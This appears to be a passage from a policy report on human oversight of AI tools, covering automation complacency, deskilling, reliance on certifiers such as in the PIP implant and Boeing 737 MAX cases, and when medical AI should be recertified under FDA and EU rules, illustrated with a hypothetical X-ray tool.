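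Explanations may make this worse. In *(Over)Trusting AI Recommendations* (2024), 90 people solved traffic route problems with an AI that either gave reasons for its recommendations or did not. People who got reasons said they were less inclined to hand work over to the system, but they behaved more complacently. This may be because reading a reason feels like checking, even though it adds no independent evidence that the route is right. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which reasons for a route change reduced complacency, but further information about timing brought it back. So the effect probably depends on what the explanation lets people verify.

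The best evidence on how checking changes over time comes from cars. In a study published in 2020, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent 20 volunteers cars with partial automation for a month. Such cars steer or keep their distance by themselves, but the driver must keep watching the road. Drivers whose car could also keep itself in the lane were more than twice as likely at the end of the month as at the beginning to show signs of disengagement, such as taking both hands off the wheel or using a phone.

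The two-hour laboratory sessions were too short to show this pattern. The sample was small, however, and drivers who take their hands off the wheel may still notice hazards. The drivers may also have learned, correctly, which roads the car handled well. But a month of uneventful motorway driving gives very little evidence about rare failures, and even less about how the car will behave after its next update.

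### Whether people lose the skill to check

People who stop checking may also get worse at it. In the model, a loss of skill lowers *d*. If a check catches only a quarter of errors rather than half, checking is worthwhile only if the user believes the error rate is at least 2.4%, rather than 1.2%. A user who has lost the skill could then be right not to check, even at an error rate that would have justified checking a year earlier, when they were better at it.

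Laboratory evidence for this is modest. Manzey and colleagues had students manage faults by hand before and after working with an automated aid. Those whose aid had taken over the repairs completely did not improve at stabilising the system, while the other groups did. Their ability to diagnose faults, which is the skill that checking requires, kept improving with practice, although the aid had supplied every diagnosis.

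The most discussed clinical evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. They examined colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI that points out polyps. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI arrived and in 22.4% in the three months after. All the doctors were experienced, so the drop was not due to trainees who had never learned to find adenomas without AI.

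Critics replied that the study was observational. It did not assign patients to the two periods at random, so those examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from those examined before. The centres were also doing many more colonoscopies by then, so tired or hurried doctors could account for some of the drop. Three months is also a short time in which to lose a skill built up over thousands of procedures. Doctors used to a marker on the screen might have been searching less actively, in which case the ability could return quickly once they knew they were working without AI. The result justifies a longer, randomised study, but it does not establish that AI makes doctors forget how to find polyps.

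### When checking less is sensible

People arguably check AI too much. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* cites a study of lung cancer on CT scans in which experienced radiologists were right about 60% of the time and an AI system about 80%. The article argues that when an AI is more accurate than the person working with it, the two together often do worse than the AI alone, because the person overrules it when it is right. In-Mind's companion piece, *Human oversight of AI*, adds that people find it harder to tell right outputs from wrong ones as systems improve.

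The model above leaves this out because it assumes that a check can only help. Suppose users wrongly overrule 1% of the correct answers they check, and each of these mistakes does as much harm as any other error. At an error rate of 2%, checking still saves 5 on average by catching errors, but it loses 4.9 by creating new ones. The net benefit is 0.1, less than the check's cost of 3, so checking an accurate system can be a waste of time even if the checker is only slightly unreliable.

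AI advice can improve accuracy overall even if people sometimes follow it when it is wrong. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), a study of people interpreting X-rays, AI feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.8 when it was wrong. On those figures, the feedback improves overall accuracy as long as the AI is right more than about 26% of the time. Students lost more from wrong feedback (9.6 points) and gained 13.0 from correct feedback, so the AI would need to be right more than about 42% of the time to help them. Any tool that a hospital would consider buying should easily exceed both thresholds.

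*(Over)Trusting AI Recommendations* traces an older version of this objection to a 2003 paper by Moray. Someone with several things to watch has to neglect some of them, and neglecting the most reliable one can be a good strategy rather than a failure of monitoring. The students who stopped calling up inessential readings fit this description, and perhaps some of the drivers do too.

Whether checking less is sensible or complacent depends on the system's real error rate, which users who have stopped checking cannot see. Suppose two radiologists both skip the second look at unflagged films. One works in a hospital that regularly compares the tool's output with patients' final diagnoses and tells staff the current miss rate. The other remembers that the tool did well in its first year. When a new X-ray detector arrives, both continue to skip the second look, and each has reason to think this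 is sensible. Only the first could find out that the miss rate has risen to one film in 500.

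## How organisations come to rely on someone else's approval

A hospital whose radiologists have stopped reading unflagged films closely could still check the X-ray tool by comparing its output with patients' final diagnoses. It may not do so, because others have already examined the tool. The hospital relies on the notified body's certificate, the notified body relies largely on the provider's documents, and the regulator relies on the notified body.

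Suppose three organisations examine a tool and each would miss one serious fault in ten. If they work independently, all three miss only one fault in 1,000. If the second and third merely confirm that the first has approved the tool, one fault in ten gets through, even though the tool has three approvals.

Organisations skip the second check for at least three reasons. Checking again costs money, people may be unsure whose job it is, and the law may protect a company because a regulator approved its product. Each reason needs a different remedy. For instance, sharing test results between hospitals would save money but would not help a hospital where nobody has the authority to switch off an AI tool.

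### The cost of checking again

To check whether the tool still catches 95% of collapsed lungs, a hospital needs perhaps 100 collapses to test it on. One film in a hundred shows a collapse, so the hospital needs about 10,000 films. At four minutes each, a radiologist would need about 667 hours to read them carefully, or four months of full-time work. Starting from final diagnoses would take less work, but somebody would still have to match them to the films. If the hospital finds a fault, every other user of the tool benefits without paying for the test.

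Many American hospitals do some testing anyway. In a 2025 study in *Health Affairs*, Nong and colleagues found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, which estimate, for example, a patient's risk of deteriorating. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested models for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had tested them for bias, such as lower accuracy for some groups of patients.

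These figures came from a 2023 survey. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, added the following year's results and separated hospitals that evaluated most of their models from those that evaluated only some:

| Hospitals using predictive AI that evaluated it for | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all or most models | 63% | 71% |
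| Accuracy, at least some models | 80% | 82% |
| Bias, all or most models | 44% | 57% |
| Bias, at least some models | 73% | 74% |
| Performance after installation, all or most models | not asked | 58% |
| Performance after installation, at least some models | not asked | 79% |

The *Health Affairs* figures are close to the "all or most" rows for 2023, so many of the hospitals that seemed not to test their models probably tested some of them. The improvement in 2024 came mainly from hospitals testing more of their models. But the hospitals were reporting on their own conduct, only about half of those invited responded, and a single test at installation could count as an evaluation of accuracy.

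Neither study shows that approval discourages testing, because neither compared certified models with uncertified ones. Many of the models handle billing or scheduling and need no approval as medical devices. Nong and colleagues found that hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them locally, which is consistent with other hospitals trusting their suppliers. But hospitals with higher operating margins also tested more, so money may explain part of the difference.

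Hospitals now have much more AI to test. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 81% of hospitals used some form of AI in 2025 and 55% used it to help interpret medical images. The study doesn't show whether testing increased along with adoption.

### Whose job it is to look

In 2024, 74% of the hospitals that Chang and colleagues studied held more than one group accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter held four groups accountable. This may be good practice, since banks also divide responsibility for their models between front-line staff, risk managers and auditors. Sharing responsibility may also let each group assume that another has done the work. In the same survey, 15% of hospitals did not know whether anyone had evaluated their models for accuracy.

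Hospitals and providers also disagree about who has the duty. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) argued that vendors must be responsible for the continuing integrity of their products, because hospitals often cannot see how a system works and some lack the staff to monitor it. That is reasonable for software faults, but the provider of the X-ray tool doesn't know that the hospital has installed a new detector, so each may wait for the other to report a problem.

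In November 2026, Marcus Schabacker, who heads the patient-safety organisation ECRI, argued that requiring a clinician to look at every image is not enough, because a brief required glance does not show how often reviewers catch serious errors (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026). For example, if a log shows that radiologists opened 10,000 films and reported no errors, the X-ray tool may have made none or the radiologists may have missed them all. A hospital has to define what reviewers should check and then audit whether they catch errors.

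Schabacker also wanted hospitals to settle, before they introduce a tool, who has the authority to intervene. A radiologist may be able to overrule one result, but somebody must also be able to suspend the tool across a department and decide when it is safe to use again.

### The PIP breast implants

The case of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French implant maker, shows how a notified body and a regulator can each be reassured by the other. PIP's approved design specified a medical-grade silicone gel from the supplier Nusil, but the company filled most of its silicone implants with an unapproved gel, which Hielard and Taix (2018) describe as cheaper, industrial-grade silicone.

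PIP began selling silicone implants in France in April 2001, and the French health products agency, AFSSAPS, inspected the company's factory that June. The inspectors found several shortcomings, including a batch of gel mixed in the wrong proportions. PIP appeared to blame a weighing error and promised tighter controls. According to AFSSAPS's *Situation Update of the Controls Regarding the Poly Implant Prothèse Company* (2012), the agency was satisfied and scheduled no further inspections because the German notified body TÜV Rheinland carried out the routine checks.

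TÜV did not send its annual reports to AFSSAPS, the French agency, and European law did not require it to. AFSSAPS's *Situation Update on Checking Procedures Performed by the Health Authorities* (2012) explains that the agency's inspectors did not prioritise PIP because they had heard of no problems from TÜV and had received no incident alerts. They had to be selective, since the agency had five to nine medical device inspectors in most of those years and close to two million devices were on the French market. The same document lists 13 TÜV audits of PIP from October 1996 to January 2010. The first has no recorded conclusion, and the other 12 were favourable.

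In 2009, a rise in reported ruptures, warnings from surgeons and a tip-off made the agency suspicious of the implants. Its inspectors visited on 16–18 March 2010, seven weeks after TÜV's last favourable audit, and discovered the fraud. The agency suspended sales on 29 March.

The audits missed the fraud largely because of what TÜV Rheinland examined. It approved the design on paper and audited the quality system, the procedures and records a maker uses to control production. TÜV says in *PIP breast implants* that it never tested the implants and that the law did not require it to. Advance notice of the audits also gave PIP time to hide the unapproved gel.

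Surprise visits might not have been enough, however. The agency gave PIP five days' notice of the inspection that exposed it, but the day before the inspection began, the inspector received a photograph of containers of a different raw material. AFSSAPS doubted that even an unannounced visit would have uncovered such an elaborate fraud without that lead. It still recommended more unannounced visits, along with checks that compare the raw materials a company buys with the products it makes. For instance, 10,000 implants of 300 grams each need about three tonnes of gel. If the approved supplier sold the company only one tonne, the auditor has found a problem even if the factory looks fine that day.

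In 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies make unannounced audits. The Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires at least one every five years, at which the notified body must test samples of the devices or of the production process. National authorities and the Commission also assess notified bodies jointly. The AI Act is less demanding. It provides for periodic audits at which a notified body may run extra tests on the AI system, but it does not require those tests or unannounced visits.

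The courts took years to decide what TÜV should have done. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that the old law did not generally require notified bodies to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, although they had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. In France, an appeals court cleared TÜV in 2015, but the highest court ordered a retrial in 2018. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) acknowledges that French appeal courts reached very different decisions in 2021.

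### The Boeing 737 MAX

PIP deceived its certifier about what it was making. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) received some information about a dangerous design change to the Boeing 737 MAX, but that information did not reach the people who needed it.

The change was to software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing originally designed it to act only at high speed, in conditions rare in commercial flight, and to move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS also relied on a single sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, so one faulty sensor could activate it.

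According to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Boeing's managers approved the redesign at a meeting on the morning of 30 March. A little over three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The committee could not establish whether the technical pilot knew about it.

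According to AIN (2020), an aviation news outlet, the FAA's flight-test personnel knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training told investigators that they did not. Boeing replied that it had told regulators about the wider operating range many times and that FAA staff had watched the new version in flight tests. Both accounts can be true, because an international panel of aviation authorities found in 2019 that Boeing had discussed MCAS with separate groups at the FAA, which made its significance hard to see. The panel also found that Boeing had not updated some certification documents after the change, including the early safety assessment.

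The FAA also relied heavily on Boeing to assess its own work. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing employees acting on the FAA's behalf. It at first kept the authority to approve two safety analyses covering MCAS, but delegated both approvals to Boeing in the last months before it certified the aircraft in March 2017. When it sent the second analysis back for corrections, it also let Boeing approve the corrected version.

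Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one flown by Lion Air on 29 October 2018 and one by Ethiopian Airlines on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading made the flight-control software MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. The Lion Air crew's manual did not describe MCAS.

Democratic staff wrote the House report, and Republicans on the committee did not endorse it, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*. However, a 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation OIG, the department's internal watchdog, supports its central finding. The audit concluded that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. That process relied on the maker to identify which changes were significant, as The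 Columbian reported, and Boeing had not identified MCAS as one of them. Following the rules more carefully would therefore not have been enough, because the rules let the FAA's attention depend on Boeing's judgement.

### When approval protects the maker

Approval can also limit what an injured person can claim. In 1996 a balloon catheter burst while a doctor was using it to widen Charles Riegel's artery. The FDA had given the catheter premarket approval, its most demanding review. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that the approval barred Riegel's state-law claims that the catheter's design and labelling were unsafe. The court reasoned that premarket approval sets federal requirements for a particular device, and that neither states nor their juries may impose different ones. Justice Ginsburg dissented, arguing that Congress had passed the device law to protect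 consumers and had not meant to take away their right to sue.

Despite this protection, patients can still sue if the maker broke the FDA's requirements, for instance by changing the approved design without permission. A company that secretly changed its materials, as PIP did, would therefore have a weak defence. The rule gives makers a reason to stick to the approved version, which discourages dangerous changes but also ones that would make the device safer.

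Makers of devices cleared through the 510(k) route get much weaker protection from lawsuits. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed claims over a pacemaker part because the FDA had found it equivalent to an earlier device rather than safe in its own right. The court noted that a 510(k) review took about 20 hours on average, compared with 1,200 for premarket approval. According to the American Hospital Association, over 96% of AI devices came through the 510(k) route, so *Riegel* protects the makers of very few of them. A maker can still try to use clearance as evidence that it took care, though courts differ on whether juries should hear it.

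*Riegel* does not protect the hospital either, but the hospital may have its own legal reason not to test the X-ray tool. If it tests the tool, finds more misses than expected and keeps using it, a patient's lawyer may be able to show that it knew about the problem. Without testing, the hospital can point to the FDA's clearance. It is unclear how often this influences hospitals, and a court might also find a hospital negligent for not testing.

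### When relying on specialists is safe

Still, not every hospital needs to repeat the certifier's work. Specialists can run larger tests and see many products, and a small local test may mislead. Suppose a small hospital tests the X-ray tool on ten collapsed lungs. A tool that catches 95% of collapses would still miss at least one about 40% of the time, while a tool that catches only 80% would catch all ten about 11% of the time. The hospital could easily reject the better tool and keep the worse one.

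Relying on a specialist is safe only if the specialist has examined what matters. Patients needed the right gel in their implants, but TÜV had audited PIP's procedures. The specialist also needs some evidence that the maker does not control, such as samples the specialist picks or a supplier's sales records. If the product changes, both the specialist and the people relying on its approval have to be told, which did not happen with MCAS. Somebody also has to monitor what the specialist cannot see, which for the X-ray tool means the hospital's new detector and the habits of its night doctors. A named person at the hospital therefore needs the job of checking them and the authority to suspend the tool.

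Accrediting the hospital itself could help with this last condition. In 2024 the American College of Radiology launched a programme that recognises radiology departments for keeping an inventory of their AI tools, having a group to govern them and monitoring how well they work. Such schemes make it harder for a hospital to leave these tasks unassigned. But an assessor who only confirms that the hospital has a committee and a written policy is auditing a quality system, as TÜV did at PIP. A better test would be to ask for the X-ray tool's current miss rate, how the hospital measured it and who would switch the tool off if the rate doubled.

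## Which changes should trigger recertification

A recertification trigger is an event, date or measured result that requires a certified system to be assessed again. For the X-ray tool, a doubled miss rate is one trigger, and a new software version or the passing of a fixed number of years could be others. Most existing rules rely on changes to the system, which are easy to define in a regulation and usually known to the provider.

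| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | How a provider can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A change to the system | Updates that the provider knows about and considers significant | New equipment, new habits among users, a supplier's unannounced swap | Call a large change small, or split it into several small ones |
| A date | Any problem the reassessment tests for, whatever the cause | Everything that happens before the date | Prepare for a familiar test, or ask for an extension once hospitals depend on the tool |
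| A measured fall in performance | Any cause that shows up in the figures, including drift | Whatever nobody measures | Choose an easy measure, a loose threshold or favourable cases |

Suppose the hospital takes 40,000 chest X-rays a year, so that the new detector raises the tool's misses from 20 a year to 80. A rule based on software changes would not trigger recertification, because the tool is still version 2.0. A yearly reassessment would come on average six months after the new detector was installed, by which time the tool would have missed 30 more collapsed lungs than with the old detector. With a four-year certificate, the average delay would be two years, and the tool would have missed 120 more. Either reassessment would reveal the problem only if the assessor tested the tool on recent films from hospitals with the new detector, because version 2.0 would score the same as before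 on the films used for the original certificate.

Monitoring could reveal the problem sooner if the hospital compares the tool's flags with final diagnoses, but only after the tool has missed some patients. It also works only if someone keeps counting the misses. It would not detect the night doctors' habit of using the tool to rule out disease, because that habit doesn't change the miss rate.

OwnYourAI summarised interviews in which AI experts preferred a new check at each update and lay users preferred an annual one. The experts' preference makes sense for software, which does not wear out. But only the annual check could catch the new detector. Thirty interviews are weak evidence of what most people want, and in any case a regulator can require both checks.

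### How the FDA judges a change

The maker of a device with a 510(k) clearance needs a new clearance before making a major change to the device's intended use or any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) contrasts this with the broader rule for high-risk devices with premarket approval. Makers of those devices need permission for any change that affects safety or effectiveness, unless an exception applies.

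Separate FDA guidance from 2017 turns the 510(k) test into questions about software. In outline, the maker works through these:

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device? If so, it needs no new submission.
2. Does it only return the device to the specification that the FDA last cleared? If so, it needs none either.
3. Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that existing safeguards do not control, or require a new safeguard? If so, the maker must submit.
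4. Could it significantly affect the device's clinical functions or its performance in its intended use? If so, the maker must submit, even if it expects an improvement.

If none of the answers requires a submission, the maker writes down its reasoning and releases the update. The FDA may see that record only if it inspects the company. Whether a change triggers review therefore depends on the maker's judgement of its significance, just as the FAA's attention to the 737 MAX depended on Boeing's. A maker in a hurry has an incentive to describe a retrained model as a return to specification.

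### Plans that the FDA approves in advance

Since December 2022, American law has let a maker ask for approval of future changes together with the device itself. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan, and if the FDA authorises it, the maker can later make the listed changes without a new submission. The agency reissued its guidance in August 2025, and the current version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends the same three parts as the 2024 text. For the X-ray tool, they might look like this:

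- The description of modifications says that the provider may retrain the model once a year on adult chest X-rays from additional American hospitals. According to Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, a plan should contain a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test.
- The modification protocol says how the provider will collect the films, retrain the model, test it and release it. It sets the pass mark in advance, for example that the new version must catch at least 95% of collapsed lungs on films from hospitals that supplied no training data.
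- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks. One risk is that the model gets better at the films it sees most often and worse at the rest.

Because of that last risk, the protocol needs a separate pass mark for each group that matters. Suppose 80% of collapses appear on films from the X-ray department and 20% on those from portable machines at the bedside, and version 2.0 catches 95% of both. The retrained version catches 98% of the first group and 86% of the second. Its overall score rises to 95.6%, so it would pass a single overall mark, although it misses almost three times as many collapses at the bedside.

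Before releasing an update, the provider checks whether the plan lists the change and whether it has followed the protocol. If both are true, it documents the change and releases the update. If the plan does not list the change, the provider applies the ordinary test. If the plan lists the change but the provider has not followed the protocol, for instance because the retrained model did not reach the pass mark, the provider will probably need a new submission. FDA warns that deviating from a plan would generally make the device illegal to sell, and that the agency may seize such devices or seek a court order. A provider that never uses its plan, or chooses to make a new submission instead, has not deviated from it.

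The agency thus approves the test in advance but does not review each result before release. This saves time, but it leaves the provider to judge its own results. To partly offset this, the guidance recommends using labels to inform users about the plan and, where appropriate, the changes made under it and the device's current performance. For example, a radiologist who reads that version 2.1 performs worse on bedside films knows to check those films more carefully.

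### The EU's "substantial modification"

Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk AI system is substantially modified, even if it stays with the same deployer. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk AI or alters its intended purpose.

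Article 43(4) expressly exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation, but only for systems that continue to learn after sale. The X-ray tool is frozen between annual retrainings, so its provider would probably have to rely on the words "foreseen or planned" in the general definition. These seem to cover annual retraining, but the Act gives much less detail than the FDA about how precise a plan has to be.

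It is also unclear when a change "affects" compliance. If a change counts only when it breaks a requirement, the rule adds little, because a provider may not sell a non-compliant system anyway. If any effect on accuracy or robustness counts, almost every unplanned retraining needs a new assessment. The Act's recital 128, a non-binding explanation of the rule, suggests the wider reading, because it refers to changes that "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying the rule.

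These provisions do not apply to the X-ray tool until August 2028. Until then, the EU's medical device law governs changes to the tool, and the provider has to tell its notified body about planned substantial changes to its quality system or its range of devices. EU guidance from 2020 gives some idea of which changes count as significant, although it concerns devices still on sale under the previous law. It treats a changed algorithm as a significant change, but not a security update.

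### Cars and security products

UN Regulation 156, which the EU applies to all new cars, covers software updates in two stages. An approval authority first certifies the carmaker's system for managing updates, for at most three years at a time. For each update, the carmaker then has to assess and record whether it affects anything covered by the vehicle's type approval, or adds or alters functions that were not there at approval. Updates to the music player usually would not, but a change to the braking software might, and the carmaker would then have to ask the authority to extend the approval or grant a new one.

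The regulation also provides for an identification number for the software relevant to each approval. An inspector can read the number from the car, and it has to change when an update leads to an extended or new approval. This helps inspectors find cars whose software does not match their approval, but the carmaker is still the first to judge whether an update matters. The United States does not apply the regulation, and American carmakers can send updates without asking an authority first.

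Under Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls, the certification body rather than the maker decides whether a change is minor or major. The maker describes its changes in an impact analysis report for the body to assess. After a minor change, the body extends the existing certificate to the new version without a full evaluation. After a major one, a laboratory evaluates the product again, reusing earlier results where it can. The decision depends on how far the change undermines the original evidence, not on how much code the maker rewrote, so a one-line change to how a smart card checks a PIN could be major.

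A medical regulator could copy this arrangement by having an outside assessor read a short report on every update. This would make mislabelling harder, but an assessor who receives hundreds of reports may start approving them as routinely as a radiologist passes unflagged films.

### Four changes to the X-ray tool

Suppose the provider of the X-ray tool makes four changes to version 2.0. The table shows the likely result of each in the United States and under the AI Act once its rules apply.

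| Change | FDA | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Security patch | No submission if the patch has no other effect | Normally no new assessment |
| Retraining on new hospitals' films | No submission if an authorised plan covers it; otherwise probably a submission | No new assessment if planned; otherwise it depends on the effect on compliance |
| Use on children | New submission | New assessment |
| Replacement language model | Probably a new submission, but no settled rules | Probably a new assessment if the change is unplanned and affects compliance |

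The security patch is the easiest case. Cybersecurity is one of the AI Act's requirements, so a patch that closes a security hole does affect compliance, but a sensible regulator would not demand a new assessment for an improvement. A patch that also replaces the operating system is harder, because recital 128 gives a change of operating system as an example of a change that can call for a new assessment.

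A plan helps most with retraining, because the provider can foresee it. Without a plan, the FDA's test for recertification is whether the new version could perform significantly differently. The provider can hardly rule this out, because retraining can change the tool's output on any film, including films it used to read correctly.

Adding children changes whom the tool is for, and a child's chest looks different from an adult's, so both sets of rules require a new review if the provider makes the change. The rules work less well if the hospital starts running children's films through the unchanged adult version. The hospital would be ignoring the instructions, but it is doubtful that this counts as a "change to an AI system" under Article 3(23), because the software is the same. The same problem arises when the night doctors use the tool to rule out disease.

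The replacement language model is the most uncertain case. If it drafts sentences about collapsed lungs, a new model could change the wording of every report, which looks like a significant effect on a clinical function. The swap could be a substantial modification under the AI Act that nobody reports, because the provider may not know about it. The Act will require providers to have written agreements with their suppliers, which could oblige suppliers to give notice of any new model.

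It is also unclear whether an American provider could cover future language models in a change control plan. The provider can describe a test, such as having radiologists compare 2,000 draft reports with the films, but it cannot describe a model that does not exist yet, and the FDA might consider such a plan too vague. In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA acknowledged that generative AI devices may carry risks that other AI devices do not. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that the agency planned to draft guidance on generative AI over the following year and hoped to finish its guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lives, which had been a draft since January 2025.

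### How small changes add up

Most rules about changes set a threshold, and a provider can make many changes in a row that each stay below it. Suppose a tool detects collapsed lungs, and its provider releases each new version as long as the detection rate falls by no more than one percentage point. If ten updates each lose one point, the tool goes from catching 95% of collapsed lungs to catching 85%, so it misses three times as many even though every update passed. This can happen without any cheating, because the provider could have accepted each loss in exchange for a faster program or fewer false alarms.

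The remedy is to compare each update with the version the regulator approved. With the same one-point margin, the first update passes at 94% and the second fails at 93%. Under the FDA's 2017 guidance, makers should compare a changed device with the version the agency most recently cleared, counting all the changes since then together. Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices* (2025) explains that the impact assessment for changes made under a plan should consider them individually and cumulatively. Common Criteria also measures changes against the certified version. The AI Act defines a substantial modification as "a change" and does not specify whether a series of small changes counts as one.

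The FDA applies the same principle when a competitor uses the X-ray tool as the predicate for its own device. The competitor must compare its device with the version the agency reviewed, not a later one the provider changed under its plan. Otherwise, the provider's unreviewed changes could become the standard for other companies' products. But once the agency clears a changed version in a new submission, that version can serve as a predicate. Each clearance therefore sets a new baseline, and a product can move far from the original over several clearances.

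Cumulative comparison also has problems. If the provider keeps using the original test films, it may gradually fit the tool to them. A provider that tries 20 retrained models on the same 1,000 films and releases the best one will get an inflated score, partly through luck. The original films also include none taken with the new detector. A better method is to keep a copy of version 2.0 and run it alongside the new version on this year's films.

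Even that comparison can mislead if the original version's performance has also dropped. On films from the new detector, version 2.0 catches 80% of collapses. If version 2.7 catches 88%, it is better than the original but still well below the 95% on the certificate. The trigger therefore needs a fixed minimum as well as a comparison, because otherwise the provider could pass indefinitely by staying ahead of a version that no longer works well.

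Small changes to the tool's approved use can also add up. A provider might extend it from adults to 17-year-olds, then to 15-year-olds, then to 12-year-olds, each time arguing that the new patients closely resemble the previous group. But 12-year-olds may be too different from the adults in the original test for its results to apply to them.

### Approvals that expire

An expiry date triggers recertification even if nobody notices a change or admits that it was significant. It also requires the provider to show that the system still deserves approval, whereas under an open-ended approval the regulator has to find a reason to act.

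The UK is using this approach to decide which AI tools its National Health Service (NHS) should use. On 23 October 2026, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technologies, published draft guidance on seven AI tools that help radiologists find prostate cancer on MRI scans. According to pharmaphorum's *Five AI tools to spot prostate cancer backed for NHS use*, the draft would let the NHS use five of them for two years while their makers collect more evidence. The makers would have to show how accurate the tools are in real hospitals and how they affect biopsies, waiting times, radiologists' workload and patients' health. NICE wanted more research on the other two tools. Healthcare Today's *NICE recommends AI tools to help spot prostate cancer* (2026) still described the guidance as a draft in early December.

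A NICE recommendation concerns use and does not replace the approval a device needs before sale. Under NICE's project scope, *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect prostate cancer on MRI* (2026), conditional recommendations last for a fixed period, after which NICE uses the new evidence to reassess the tools for routine use. Existing approvals left important questions open. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to NICE draft guidance and evidence generation plan*, the urologist Prabhakar Rajan distinguished promising performance in spotting abnormalities from evidence that patients do better.

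The scope also says that the tools use fixed algorithms, which cannot adapt in real time to data from clinical practice. But their makers can still release new versions. If a maker replaces its model after 18 months, three-quarters of the two-year period will have been spent testing a version that hospitals no longer use. One product was already changing before the period began. In March, the scope listed it as Prostate Suite, formerly Quantib Prostate, with one component still awaiting regulatory approval, and by October it appeared as DeepHealth Prostate.

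A time limit therefore works better with a duty to report changes. NICE proposed this combination for AI tools that look for polyps during colonoscopies. Under the monitoring plan it put out for consultation, NICE would contact the companies every year, and they would have to report new safety concerns and significant software changes that could affect the evidence. pharmaphorum's *NICE backs five AI tools for bowel cancer screening* reported that the NHS could use five such tools for four years while their makers gathered evidence.

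The plan would let NICE withdraw its guidance if the evidence was late, but a company could also ask for more time. Extensions are the main weakness of expiry dates, because withdrawing a product gets harder as more people depend on it. When the EU introduced stricter rules for medical devices, thousands of products needed new certificates and the notified bodies could not issue them in time. In 2023 the EU extended the deadlines from 2024 to 2027 or 2028, depending on the type of device, to avoid shortages. In December 2025, the Commission proposed replacing the five-year limit on medical device certificates with periodic reviews by notified bodies. These reviews could find the same faults as a renewal, but a certificate would stay valid unless somebody withdrew it.

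### Whether recertification delays safety fixes

A strict trigger could make patients less safe by delaying or discouraging fixes. Suppose the provider learns about the new detector and develops an update that restores the tool's old miss rate. If the update has to wait four months for a review, the tool will miss 20 more collapsed lungs in the imaginary hospital than it would have with the update, or 2,000 more across 100 similar hospitals. The cost of a review may also discourage the provider from fixing smaller faults, or lead it to save the fixes for one large release.

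A change control plan avoids this delay only for changes that the provider foresaw, and dangerous faults are often unexpected. The FDA's exemption for returning a device to its specification covers some unforeseen changes, but probably not this one, because the original specification may not include the new detector.

Regulators can also let the provider release the fix first and assess it afterwards. The EU's version of Common Criteria lets makers distribute patches for critical security holes while the re-evaluation takes place. In the meantime, the provider of a medical tool can warn hospitals about the fault the same day, so that radiologists read films from the new detector with extra care.

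Releasing an update before its review is risky because a hurried fix may contain a new fault. Suppose a hidden fault would cause 50 additional missed collapses in the hospital before anyone found it, and waiting for the review would cause 20. Releasing the update immediately is then better if the chance of such a fault is below 40%. Most urgent fixes should meet that condition easily. For an update that only makes the tool's screen easier to read, waiting causes no missed collapses, so even a small chance of a hidden fault is a reason to finish the review first.

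## How software assurance ties approval to the running version

A rule about when to reassess the X-ray tool is of little use if nobody can tell which version a hospital is running. Engineers address this through software assurance, which means showing that a program does what it should and keeps doing so as it changes. Six practices help keep an approval tied to the version in use: version identity, change impact analysis, regression testing, staged release, rollback and a log of which version ran when.

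### One update in six steps

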